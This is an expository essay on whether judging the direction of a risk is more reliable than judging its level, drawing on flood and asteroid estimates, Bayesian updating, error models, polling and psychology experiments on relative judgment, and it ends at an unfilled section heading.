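# Are judgments about the direction of risk more reliable than judgments of its level?

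## What it means to judge a risk's level or its direction

A judgment about risk can concern how large a danger is or which way it is moving. People often judge one without the other. An official may have no idea how probable a terrorist attack is and still state firmly that the threat has grown since last year. Intelligence analysts, flood engineers and doctors make both kinds of judgment, as do people now trying to track the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Which kind is safer to make depends on exactly what each judgment asserts, and ordinary talk of "rising risk" leaves that vague. Judgments of direction seem safer because they commit the speaker to less.

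### Level, direction and size of change

The *level* of a risk is how large it is at one time, as a probability or a rate. Its *direction* is whether it has risen, fallen or stayed the same since a stated earlier time. The *size of change* is how much it rose or fell.

Rainfall estimates for Houston illustrate a risk's level, its direction and the size of its change. Most American cities and counties require builders to plan for the "100-year storm". *Floods*, a US Geological Survey guide, explains that such an event has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, and that two can occur in consecutive years. In 2018 the US weather and oceans agency, NOAA, replaced rainfall estimates for Texas that dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Under the old estimates, Houston's 100-year storm was 13 inches of rain. Under the new ones it is 18 inches, and a 13-inch storm is a 25-year event. So the estimated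 level for a 13-inch storm went from 1% a year to 4% a year. The direction is up, and the size of the change is three percentage points, or a factor of four.

Anyone who knows the level of a risk at two times can work out the direction and size of the change, but knowing the direction isn't enough to work out the level. A Houston engineer who heard only that heavy storms had become more frequent would know that the old drains were too small, but not how big to make the new ones. Even a fourfold change means little without a starting point. Hilda Bastian explains in Scientific American's *5 Shortcuts to Keep Data on Risks in Perspective* that tripling or halving a tiny risk, such as 0.01%, makes almost no difference to the person facing it, while the same change to a 20% risk could matter a great deal.

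The size of a change in risk also depends on the scale. In percentage points, a rise from 1% to 4% equals a rise from 50% to 53%, although most people would call the first much bigger. Ratios of probabilities are limited because no probability can exceed 100%, so a 50% risk cannot quadruple. For this reason statisticians often work with *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p / (1 − p). They also use the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*. Multiplying the odds by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

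| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 4% | 1 to 24 | −3.18 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 53% | 53 to 47 | 0.12 |

On the log-odds scale, the Houston change is 1.42 units and the move from 50% to 53% is 0.12. This scale has no floor or ceiling, so it is convenient for checking whether the errors in two estimates cancel. A change has the same direction on all of these scales because they rise together, so people who disagree about how to measure it can still agree on which way it went.

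### Three meanings of "the risk is rising"

Sometimes the danger itself has grown. Dams, diversions and building on land that used to absorb rain all alter a river's flow. Warmer air holds more moisture and produces heavier downpours. In such cases, a perfectly informed observer would have estimated a lower risk before the change than after it.

An estimate can also rise while the danger stays the same, because the people making the estimate learned something. In December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, between 40 and 90 metres wide, that had a small chance of striking Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) put that chance at 1.2% on 29 January and had raised it to 1.8% by 6 February. The figure peaked at 2.8% on 18 February, halved the next day and had dropped to 0.001% a week later, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant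 impact risk* (2025), although nothing had happened to the asteroid.

Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* explains why an impact probability can rise and then collapse. Astronomers compute an ellipse that covers the positions the asteroid might occupy on the date of the possible impact, and the probability reflects how many of the possible orbits in it hit Earth. New observations shrink the ellipse. While Earth is still inside, it fills a larger share of the ellipse, so the probability climbs. Once Earth is outside, the probability collapses. The same asteroid later had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, until observations in February 2026 ruled that out too. NASA (2026) attributed the change to better knowledge of the asteroid's position in 2032, not to a shift in its orbit.

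A third way to get a bigger number is to lengthen the period. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* gives a home with a 1% yearly chance of flooding a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage, and *What's Your Flood Risk?*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, gives 1 in 4 for high-risk zones. If the yearly chance stays constant and one year's flood does not affect the next, the chance of avoiding a flood is 0.99 in one year and 0.99 to the power 30, or 0.74, over 30 years. That leaves a 0.26 chance of at least one flood. At 4% a year, the 30-year chance is 71%. A homeowner who hears "1%" from one source and "26%" from another has learned nothing about a trend, because a claim about direction has to compare periods of the same length.

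Real cases such as Houston's mix these meanings. NOAA's revision drew on decades of additional rainfall data, more stations and better methods, so part of the rise from 1% to 4% may be a correction. Inside Climate News' *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026) reports specialists' views on this question after floods in South Texas. John Nielsen-Gammon, the state climatologist, expects higher values from climate change, but thinks that a hotspot west of San Antonio may be partly due to improved measurement and modelling. Matthew Berg, a scientist at a risk management firm, points to historical accounts of floods there which suggest that the risk was always higher than the models showed. He asks how much of the increase is statistical and how much is "the ground shifting under our feet". If 13 inches had always been a 25-year storm in Houston, the official figure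 would still have quadrupled, with no change in the weather. The estimate certainly rose, but the conclusion that the danger also rose is an inference, and any error in the old level affects it.

### Why a good estimate has no predictable drift

Nielsen-Gammon's office expects extreme rainfall in Texas to keep intensifying as temperatures increase, so a forecaster can sensibly believe that a 13-inch storm will be more likely in 2050 than it is today. But she should not expect to raise her estimate of the chance in 2050. If she now puts that chance at 6% and expects that, on average, she will have revised it to 8% by next summer, she already has grounds for 8% and should move to it now.

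*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the exact rule from probability theory, which is that the expected later belief equals the present belief. If the estimate that each possible piece of evidence would produce is weighted by the chance of seeing that evidence, the weighted estimates add up to today's estimate. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves that a patient's estimated risk of disease has the same property, so after a test result changes the estimate, it should show no systematic tendency to keep moving the same way. The paper adds that this is an idealization, because the risks that doctors and models estimate only approximate the correct ones.

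The rule constrains the average revision, though people often misread it as a rule about direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows the difference in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) with an example he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and a sign one mile down will tell you if there is none. If there is a waterfall, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your present chance of dying is 8%. You can predict with 80% confidence that in a mile your estimate will rise to 10%, because you will have seen no sign. There is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will drop to zero. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall average out to your present estimate, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%.

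Lopsided expectations of this kind are common, and they can produce long runs of small revisions in one direction. The house with a 26% chance of flooding within thirty years is an example. After one dry year, the chance for the remaining twenty-nine is 25.3%, and after ten dry years it is 18%. Each year, the owner can be 99% sure that the estimate will fall slightly, with a 1% chance that a flood will raise it to 100%. The estimate falls in dry years even though the yearly danger stays the same. The principle requires only that rational updates average zero, so their direction can still be predictable. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests language models for predictable changes of belief, overstates the principle when it infers that the direction cannot be predicted from the starting belief.

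There is still a limit on how far a foreseeable rise can go. Carlsmith points out that nobody should give more than a 1-in-x chance to their own estimate growing x-fold, since otherwise the average of their possible later estimates would exceed their present one. ESA warned from the start that the asteroid's figure might well rise before it fell. An ideal forecaster at 1.2% could have agreed with that warning and given up to a two-in-three chance of later reaching 1.8%, but no more than a 43% chance of ever reaching 2.8%.

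Carlsmith also applied the rule to his own estimates. He had published a 5% probability of catastrophe from AI by 2070, together with a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Those figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed, but he realized that he expected to be far more alarmed than that if he ever faced one. Because he could foresee the direction in which his estimate would move, he concluded that its current level of 5% was too low.

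A run of upward revisions does not establish that a danger is growing or that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Slow reaction shows up in *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and the share of events that happen. When a calibrated forecaster assigns 80% to many events, about 80% of them occur, and this should hold for tenth revisions as well as first guesses. Checking calibration takes many questions with known outcomes.

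### Consistent answers and correct answers

"Reliable" can refer to two properties that metrologists, who study measurement, distinguish. The international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement precision* as how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and *measurement trueness* as how close the average of infinitely many measurements would come to a reference value. Random error reduces precision, and systematic error reduces trueness. A kitchen scale that always reads 500 grams too heavy is precise but wrong. It still correctly shows whether a bag of flour has got lighter since yesterday, which is the intuition behind trusting judgments of a risk's direction over judgments of its level.

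Judgments of extreme risk can agree closely even when no one can check whether they are correct. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in a 2023 survey, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

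If reliable means giving the same answer each time, the models as a group are much more reliable than the experts, but that is weak evidence of who is right. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. If the models absorbed the same published polls, the 241 answers carry far less information than 241 independent ones would. Models released from March 2026 onwards agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. Shared training data could explain the closer agreement just as well as growing insight could.

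The models' answers varied somewhat with price, which Kauk uses as a rough proxy for capability. A tenfold higher price was associated with odds 1.29 times as high, which is the difference between an estimate of 10% and one of about 12.5%. No reference value exists to show whether the cheaper or the more expensive models are closer to the truth. For floods, the USGS asks for at least ten years of flow records before estimating frequency, and hydrologists have more confidence in thirty. Nobody can assemble such a record for human extinction, so there is no way to test whether the models' 10% or the researchers' 5% is well calibrated.

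### The claim to be tested

The claim is that a judge is more likely to be correct when saying whether a risk is higher, lower or unchanged compared with a stated earlier time than when saying how large that risk is. "Higher" means that the danger itself is greater when compared over periods of equal length.

To compare the two kinds of judgment fairly, the same person has to judge both the level and the direction of the same risk. If a hydrologist judges the trend in floods more accurately than a newcomer judges their frequency, the difference may be due only to expertise. Likewise, people may judge the trend in car accidents better than the level of nuclear risk only because car accidents are frequent and leave records.

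Judgments of level and direction also need to be scored in the same way. A stated level such as 3% is almost never exactly right, whereas a random guess between "up" and "down" is right half the time if the risk has changed at all, so simply counting correct answers would favor direction. A fairer test asks yes-or-no questions about both, such as whether the risk is higher than last year and whether it is above 2%. Agreement among judges cannot replace such a test. If one researcher puts a risk at 2% and another at 40%, they cannot both be right about its level. Both may be right that it has grown, but they may also agree because they read the same alarming article.

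## When comparing two estimates cancels error and when it adds error

Comparing two estimates of a risk removes the errors they share, just as a scale that always reads too heavy by the same amount still shows a change in weight correctly. But the comparison also combines the errors they do not share, so it can be less accurate than either estimate alone.

### A model of two reports

Suppose that a judge reports on the same risk twice, a year apart, in log-odds. Each report is the sum of three things:

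report = true value + stable bias + noise

*Stable bias* is an error that the judge makes in the same way each time. A pessimist who always gives odds about 4.5 times too high adds 1.5 to the log-odds in both years. *Noise* is error that varies from one report to the next, perhaps because of mood or a recent headline. Judges may also change their standards between the two dates, and the model treats that shift as *drift*. If x is the true value, b the bias, e the noise and d the drift, then:

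- first report = x₁ + b + e₁
- second report = x₂ + b + d + e₂
- difference = (x₂ − x₁) + d + (e₂ − e₁)

The bias disappears, however large it was. The drift remains, and there are now two noise terms instead of one.

Let B, S and D be the typical sizes of the bias, the noise in one report and the drift. "Typical" means the root mean square: square the errors, average them and take the square root. Let r be the correlation between the two noise terms, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If bias, noise and drift are unrelated to one another, the mean squared errors are:

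- level: B² + S²
- change: 2S²(1 − r) + D²

The two noise terms contribute S² each, and the part they share, 2rS², cancels. If there is no drift and the noise is unrelated, the change has a smaller error than the level only if B is larger than S. Comparison then reduces error for a judge who is consistently wrong but increases it for one who is right on average but erratic.

A judge gets the direction right when the error does not reverse the sign of the true change. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of this is the standard normal cumulative probability at the size of the true change divided by the square root of the second mean squared error.

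If, for illustration, B = 1.5, S = 0.4, and r and D are both zero, the typical error is √2.41, or 1.55, for the level and √0.32, or 0.57, for the change. An error of 1.55 multiplies or divides the odds by 4.7, so the judge could easily report a true risk of 1% as 0.2% or 4.6%. An error of 0.57 multiplies or divides the odds by only 1.8. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds, and the judge will call it a rise about 89% of the time. A 10% rise in the odds adds only 0.095, and the judge will call that correctly about 57% of the time, little better than tossing a coin.

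| Noise correlation (r) | Drift (D) | Typical error of the change | Chance of calling a doubling correctly | Chance of calling a 10% rise correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 89% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 96% | 59% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 73% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.08 | 74% | 54% |

If the same judge is asked whether the risk is above 2%, and the true odds are twice the odds at that threshold, the judge will answer correctly 67% of the time, compared with 89% for a doubling over time. To reach 89% on the level question, the true odds would have to be 6.7 times the threshold odds. The judge is clearly more reliable about direction when the odds differ from the threshold by the same ratio as they changed over time, but in practice the two ratios are seldom equal. If the true risk is 20%, the judge will correctly place it above 2% about 95% of the time, but if that risk rose by a tenth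 last year, the judge will do little better than chance at telling whether it rose. Many risks change slowly, and for those the direction may be harder to judge than the level, even though the estimate of change has a smaller error.

The correlation between the noise in two reports depends on how the judge makes them. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, expect "linked" observations, such as two made by the same observer, to correlate more closely than independent ones. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, think that some random influences persist and push both scores the same way. This is one reason to have the same person judge both dates, perhaps side by side. Psychologists have tested side-by-side judgment in its own right.

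How much error cancels also depends on the scale used to measure the change. The pessimist who multiplies all odds by 4.5 will report a true 1% as 4.3% and a true 2% as 8.4%. The reported change is exactly right in log-odds but about four times too large in percentage points. The direction is correct on both scales. If the bias varies with the level of risk, as when someone exaggerates small risks more than large ones, only part of it cancels.

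### Temperature records

Climate scientists rely on this kind of cancellation. They usually plot *anomalies*, which are departures from the average over a baseline period, instead of absolute temperatures. A station on a cold hillside reads low every year, but that does not affect its anomaly. *Observations, Reanalyses and the Elusive Absolute Global Mean Temperature* (Gavin, 2017), a post on the blog RealClimate, gives the global average for 1981–2010 as 287.4 K (14.3°C), plus or minus 0.5 K. The uncertainty in recent yearly anomalies is about 0.05 K, a tenth as much.

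Adding the baseline temperature back to the anomalies also adds its uncertainty, which makes years harder to compare. Gavin calculates absolute temperatures of 287.7, 287.8 and 288.0 kelvin for 2014, 2015 and 2016, each plus or minus 0.5, so nobody could tell from those figures alone which year was warmest. He compares the anomaly method to marking a child's height on a doorpost, which shows growth even if nobody knows how far the floor is above sea level.

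Estimating temperature anomalies also takes fewer stations than estimating temperatures. Montreal is generally much cooler than New York, but when one has a colder month than normal, the other usually does too. Scientists can therefore estimate the anomaly at places between stations much more reliably than the temperature itself.

The errors do not cancel if the baseline estimate changes. In 1997 a NOAA summary gave the global average as 62.45°F, and in 2016 the agency gave 58.69°F for a record-breaking year. The year 2016 was about 0.9°F warmer than 1997, but subtracting one figure from the other gives a cooling of almost 4°F. The two figures rested on different estimates of the baseline, and the difference between those estimates (D in the model) was several times larger than the real change and had the opposite sign.

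### Who answers the poll

Polling firms find and weight their respondents differently, so a firm's polls may consistently lean towards one party, which pollsters call a *house effect*. Comparing a firm's latest poll with its previous one removes this lean, but comparing it with another firm's poll mixes any real change in support with the difference between the two house effects. The trend in one firm's polls is therefore usually a better guide to changes in support than a series that combines polls from several firms.

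Comparing two polls is not a safe guide to whether opinion has changed, as the 2012 US presidential election showed. Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points in the polling average in mid-September. After their first debate, on 3 October, Romney led by slightly over 1 point, and commentators described a large shift of voters. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, argue that most of the swing came from a change in who answered. Two Pew Research Center polls, one in September and one just after the debate, moved from a 51–42 Obama lead to a 46–46 tie. Between them, the share of respondents who recalled voting for the Republican John McCain in 2008 rose from 32% to 37%, and the share who recalled voting for Obama fell from 47% to 42%. Votes cast in 2008 could not have changed, which suggests that the mix of respondents had. But respondents might instead have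 misremembered their vote after the debate, and Pew's polls could not settle the question because Pew interviewed different people each time.

A panel survey can help separate changes in opinion from changes in who responds. Gelman and colleagues repeatedly interviewed Xbox users over the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign, recording each person's party, ideology and 2008 vote at the first interview. The panel was very unrepresentative of voters, because 93% were men and two-thirds were under 30. When the researchers adjusted only for demographic traits such as age, sex, race and education, Obama's support fell six points in the four days after the first debate, much as in the media polls. When they also adjusted for the political traits, it fell two to three points. Around the debate, 0.5% of panelists switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% switched the other way. Much of the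 apparent drop arose because, for two weeks, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take the survey.

A separate panel run by the RAND Corporation supports this account. It polled the same 3,666 people every week, and about 80% responded, compared with under 10% for a typical Pew poll. In the RAND panel, Obama's share of the two-party vote dipped to 51% after the debate, while in Pew's polls it dropped from 55% to 48%. Gelman and colleagues accept that the RAND panel may be biased about the level of Obama's support, but it could still track the change because mostly the same people answered each time.

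The ordinary polls got the direction right, since Obama lost some support, but they more than doubled the size of the loss. Many also put Romney ahead, while the fully adjusted Xbox figures had Obama leading throughout. In a later blog post, *Remember that paper we wrote the mythical swing voter* (2019), one of the researchers says the finding surprised them and credits the blogger Mark Palko with describing in 2012 how small real swings become big swings in the polls.

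Drift of this kind is more troublesome than the model assumes, because one event caused both the drift and the true change, and the model treats them as unrelated. *Dont believe the bounce* (2016) describes the same pattern in the next presidential election, when Donald Trump's supporters became keener to answer surveys after the Republican convention and Democrats did after theirs. News that might change a quantity also changes who reports on it, which can distort counts of incidents too. Drift can also produce a trend by itself. In the worked example, a judge whose standard rises by 1 unit of log-odds will report an increase 96% of the time when the risk has not changed.

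A single judge's standard can also change between two estimates. In *Response shift in hearing related quality of life after cochlear implantation*, patients rated their quality of life before and after receiving a hearing implant, and their total score rose by 15.3 points. After the operation they also rated how they had been before it. These ratings were 7.0 points higher than the ones they had given at the time, which left a gain of 8.4 points when they judged both states by the same standard. The split between real gain and changed standard is approximate because it depends on how well patients remembered their earlier condition. The researchers would have had no sign of a shift without the third rating, and Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, makes the general point that two readings alone cannot separate a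 real change from a change in the standard behind them.

### Why test theorists distrust difference scores

Psychologists who study tests have long warned against subtracting one score from another, which looks like the opposite of the climate scientists' advice. Their argument uses a special meaning of *reliability*, namely the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between people. If two tests have equal spreads, equal reliability R and unrelated errors, and their scores correlate at c, the reliability of the difference is:

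(R − c) / (1 − c)

If two good tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate at 0.8, the difference between the scores has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half of the variation in people's measured gains is noise. Cronbach and Furby used a more general version of this formula and concluded that gain scores "are rarely useful".

Rogosa and Willett replied in 1983 with *Demonstrating the Reliability of the Difference Score in the Measurement of Change*. According to Willett's summary in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, the reply uses algebra and a worked example to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. If people change by very different amounts, their first and second scores correlate less closely, which makes the difference more reliable. In the formula, lowering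 c from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.5 to 0.8. Williams and Zimmerman add that assuming equal spread makes difference scores look least reliable, and that correlated errors raise reliability further. Mohiyeddini accepts that difference scores can be reliable, but objects that careful studies tend to produce unreliable ones, because they give the same stable test at short intervals to people who change only modestly.

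Both sides' algebra is correct, as an example shows. Suppose scores have a variance of 100 and a reliability (R) of 0.9, so that true differences between people account for 90 of the variance and error for 10. Subtracting one score from another doubles the error variance to 20. The variance of true differences falls from 90 to 20, because people who scored high the first time mostly scored high the second time too. Reliability therefore drops from 0.9 to 20 / 40, or 0.5. The typical error grows only from 3.2 points to 4.5, so most of the drop comes from the smaller true differences between people.

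Now suppose that every pupil truly gains ten points. The correlation rises to 0.9 and the reliability of the gain falls to zero, since pupils' gains don't really differ. *Beyond classical metrics* describes the extreme case, in which even a perfect measure has a reliability close to zero or undefined. Yet the measured gain, with an error of 4.5 points, is still positive for about 99% of these pupils. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains this by separating *absolute* reliability, the size of the error, from *relative* reliability, the error compared with the differences between people. His example is the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Researchers can show this slowing in small samples, but people's scores often correlate poorly with their scores on a retest.

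Someone can tell whether one particular risk has grown if the error in the estimated change is small compared with the change, even if relative reliability is low. But the test theorists' warning applies in full to judging which of twenty risks has grown most, because that requires ranking them. If all twenty have roughly doubled, the differences in their reported growth will mostly be noise.

Cronbach and Furby's other complaint also applies to risk estimates. The error in a first score enters the gain with its sign reversed, so people who scored low by bad luck will appear to improve. An agency that returns to the experts who gave last year's lowest estimates will probably hear higher ones, even if neither the danger nor the experts' opinions have changed.

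Averaging several judges' estimates reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Even Cronbach and Furby regard the difference between two group averages as the best available estimate of the average change. If four judges with the values in the worked example have independent noise, their average detects a doubling 99% of the time, up from 89% for one judge, and a 10% rise 63% of the time, up from 57%. But if all four share a drift of 1, because they read the same news or work from the same revised definition, averaging raises the rate for a doubling only from 73% to 75%, and adding more judges could not raise it above 76%.

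A judge must also decide when to say "unchanged", because two noisy reports will almost never be equal. Clinicians often use a rule of *reliable change*, which counts a change only if it is larger than 1.96 times the typical error of the difference. Noise alone would exceed that threshold no more than 5% of the time. *Psychometric evaluation of the subjective well-being measure GP-CORE* applies this rule to older adults in Sweden. In *The Efficacy of a Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for War-Affected Young Migrants*, the typical error on a trauma symptom questionnaire was 5.09 points for one score and 7.19 for the difference between two, so a participant's score had to move by about 14 points to count as changed. The average starting score was under 21. Under the same rule, the judge in the worked example could report an increase only if the estimated odds had at least tripled. This would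 limit false alarms, but the judge would miss about three out of four true doublings.

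## How well people compare two risks put side by side

In the model above, a judge who always errs by the same factor still gets comparisons right. Psychologists have tested whether real people behave this way, first with tones and lengths and later with prices and causes of death. People put two things in order more accurately than they estimate either one. But this advantage shrinks when the two are close, and it does not extend to judging how far apart they are.

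### Naming a tone by its rank

In an *absolute identification* task, a person hears or sees one item at a time from a set that varies in a single respect, such as pitch, and has to give its rank. *Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) describes a classic version from 1952, in which listeners heard one tone between 100 and 8,000 Hz, gave its number, learned the right answer and heard the next tone about 25 seconds later. They made no mistakes with up to four tones in the set. Errors increased from five tones on, and listeners with fourteen tones did no better than someone who could identify about five perfectly. But when people hear two tones as a pair, they can distinguish about 2,000 steps in the same range of pitch.

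Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, list similar limits on how many items people can identify by loudness, saltiness, line length or brightness. Most fall between three and eight items. Spacing the items further apart barely helps, and listeners who can tell two neighboring tones apart almost perfectly when they hear only those two confuse them when they belong to a larger set. The difficulty therefore lies in placing one isolated item on a scale, not in hearing the difference between tones.

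Errors also depend on the previous tone, because people judge a tone to be closer to the one before it than it is. Stewart and colleagues explain this with a *relative judgment model*, in which listeners keep no long-term memory of how loud each tone is. They judge the difference between the current tone and the previous one, then add it to the correct answer for the previous tone. If that tone was number 4 and the current one seems two steps louder, they say 6. The model reproduces the limit on how many items people can identify, the bias towards the previous item and people's greater accuracy at the two ends of the range. It also fits an earlier finding that listeners confuse neighboring tones less when successive tones are at most one step apart than when the sequence includes larger jumps.

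If the model is right, people judge the level of something only by comparing it with something else. Laming has argued for decades that all judgment is relative in this way. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the idea by asking people to make such comparisons explicitly. Participants identified eight line lengths by rank, and in a second experiment they reported the size of the jump from one line to the next. They judged the jumps poorly. Predictions of identification based on the jumps they got right showed the reverse of the pattern in the real identification data. Results from a task in which people picked the match for a target line from a ring of eight lines were much closer to the identification data, with similar confusions and the same advantage at the ends of the range. Guest and colleagues conclude that people compare each item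 with remembered examples of the whole set.

Both accounts make judgment depend on a standard of comparison, but they disagree about whether that standard is the last item or a stored set. The poor performance on jumps bears more directly on risk. Participants had to state the size of a difference, not just which line was longer, and someone may see at once that one thing exceeds another and still be bad at saying by how much.

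### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

People often have to set prices, like probabilities, without a clear standard. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students priced the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

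In a second experiment, 132 people heard a shrill 30-second tone. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40, but the ratios between the prices for different durations were about the same in every group. The irrelevant number had in effect shifted all of a group's prices by about the same proportion, so it had little effect on how the group priced one duration relative to another.

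The arbitrary half of this result has held up less well in replications than the orderly half. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes one repetition that found no effect of the irrelevant number (the *anchor*) and another that found an effect for five of six products. In the paper's own first experiment, with 116 students, the top fifth offered between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much as the bottom fifth, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the shrill tone in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. Their effect was about half the original in percentage terms and was not statistically significant. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the repetition was too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. *Fifty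 Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large effect overall but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake, and both conditions applied to the students with the social security numbers.

The independent repetitions deserve more weight than the original. Maniadis and colleagues report that the original data from the tone experiment are lost. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, a journal retracted a different paper Ariely co-wrote in September 2026, after other researchers found signs of tampering in its data. That retraction does not concern the 2003 experiments.

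When Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments, they sorted the students in each of their first two into five groups by anchor. In all ten groups, the average price was higher for the keyboard than for the mouse, and higher for the fancy dinner than for the normal one. But these were easy comparisons. The results suggest that people order clearly unequal things well and that their prices are less arbitrary than the original experiments implied.

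People can also rank things sensibly from an unsound starting point. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if they received $2. Of the first group, 35% then wanted to attend for free, compared with 8% of the second. In a similar experiment, both groups attached larger sums to longer readings, but one group was paying and the other being paid, so they disagreed about whether a reading was worth having at all. Similarly, a panel that raises its estimate of a danger after bad news and lowers it after good news has not shown that its original estimate was reasonable.

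### Judging causes of death

The best-known evidence about risk itself comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In that study, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared 106 pairs of causes of death in the United States. For each pair, they chose the likelier cause and estimated how many times likelier it was.

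Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that people could generally pick the more common cause of death once it was at least twice as common. Grouping the students' answers by the true ratio shows that this overstates their accuracy when the ratio was not much above two.

| How many times more common the likelier cause was | Pairs | Average share of students who chose correctly | Lowest and highest share |
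|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 22 | 50% | 20% to 99% |
| 1.9 to 2.4 | 11 | 58% | 17% to 85% |
| 4.8 to 5.5 | 10 | 75% | 62% to 91% |
| 9.4 to 11 | 10 | 73% | 53% to 88% |
| 18 to 22 | 10 | 78% | 42% to 97% |

The students' estimates of the ratios were much less accurate than their judgments of order. Car accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes. Almost all the students (99%) knew that car accidents killed more, but on average they estimated that car accidents killed 356 times as many. Students also underestimated some ratios. Asthma killed over 900 times as many people as botulism, but they thought it killed only slightly more. A lucky guess is more likely to get the order right than the ratio, but that hardly explains an error of more than two hundredfold.

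The students' errors on the close pairs show that people share mistaken beliefs about particular causes of death. The students averaged 50% correct, as they would have by guessing, but guessing would have split them about evenly on every pair. Instead, most of them chose the wrong cause in 14 of the 22. For example, stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of students picked it, and on average they thought accidents were 25 times more common.

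Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguish two biases in how people estimate the frequency of causes of death. People overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, which narrows the range of their estimates but keeps the causes in the right order. They also overestimate some specific causes and underestimate others, which can reverse the order. The researchers traced this second bias partly to how often people hear about a cause and how memorable it is, and found that warning people about the bias did not help them correct for it. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, disputes the common view that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, and locates the bias in media coverage rather than in people's minds. A bias specific to strokes does not cancel out when someone compares strokes with accidents.

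### Preferring more safety without paying in proportion

People offered two safety measures at the same price will choose the one that removes more risk. If they value safety consistently and the risks are small, the amount they would pay should rise roughly in proportion to the risk removed. For example, removing a risk of 6 in 100,000 should be worth about six times as much as removing a risk of 1 in 100,000.

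The prices that people set for the shrill tone rose much more slowly than its duration. Making the sound six times as long only a little more than doubled the average price, from 28 to 66 cents, even though each person priced every duration. In a later experiment with longer sounds, people priced their first sound without another to compare it with. Those who began with 100 seconds asked for $3.78, and those who began with 600 seconds asked for $5.16, only 1.4 times as much. The first group then worked up to $7.15 for 600 seconds, while the second worked down to $2.01 for 100 seconds. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, but the amounts depended largely on the duration they started with.

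Noise is only an analogy for risk, and ten minutes of it may not be exactly six times as unpleasant as 100 seconds. But people probably have the same difficulty judging risk reductions, because a figure such as "3 in 100,000" means little in isolation. Ariely and colleagues cite a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a drunk-driving conviction. The first candidate got better ratings from people who saw only one of the two, but people who saw both preferred the second, because the comparison showed them how much the extra jobs mattered.

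When a survey asks residents what they would pay for a flood wall, doubling the protection in the question may hardly change their answers. The survey may therefore show that residents want the wall, but not how much they value each unit of safety.

### From two present risks to one risk at two times

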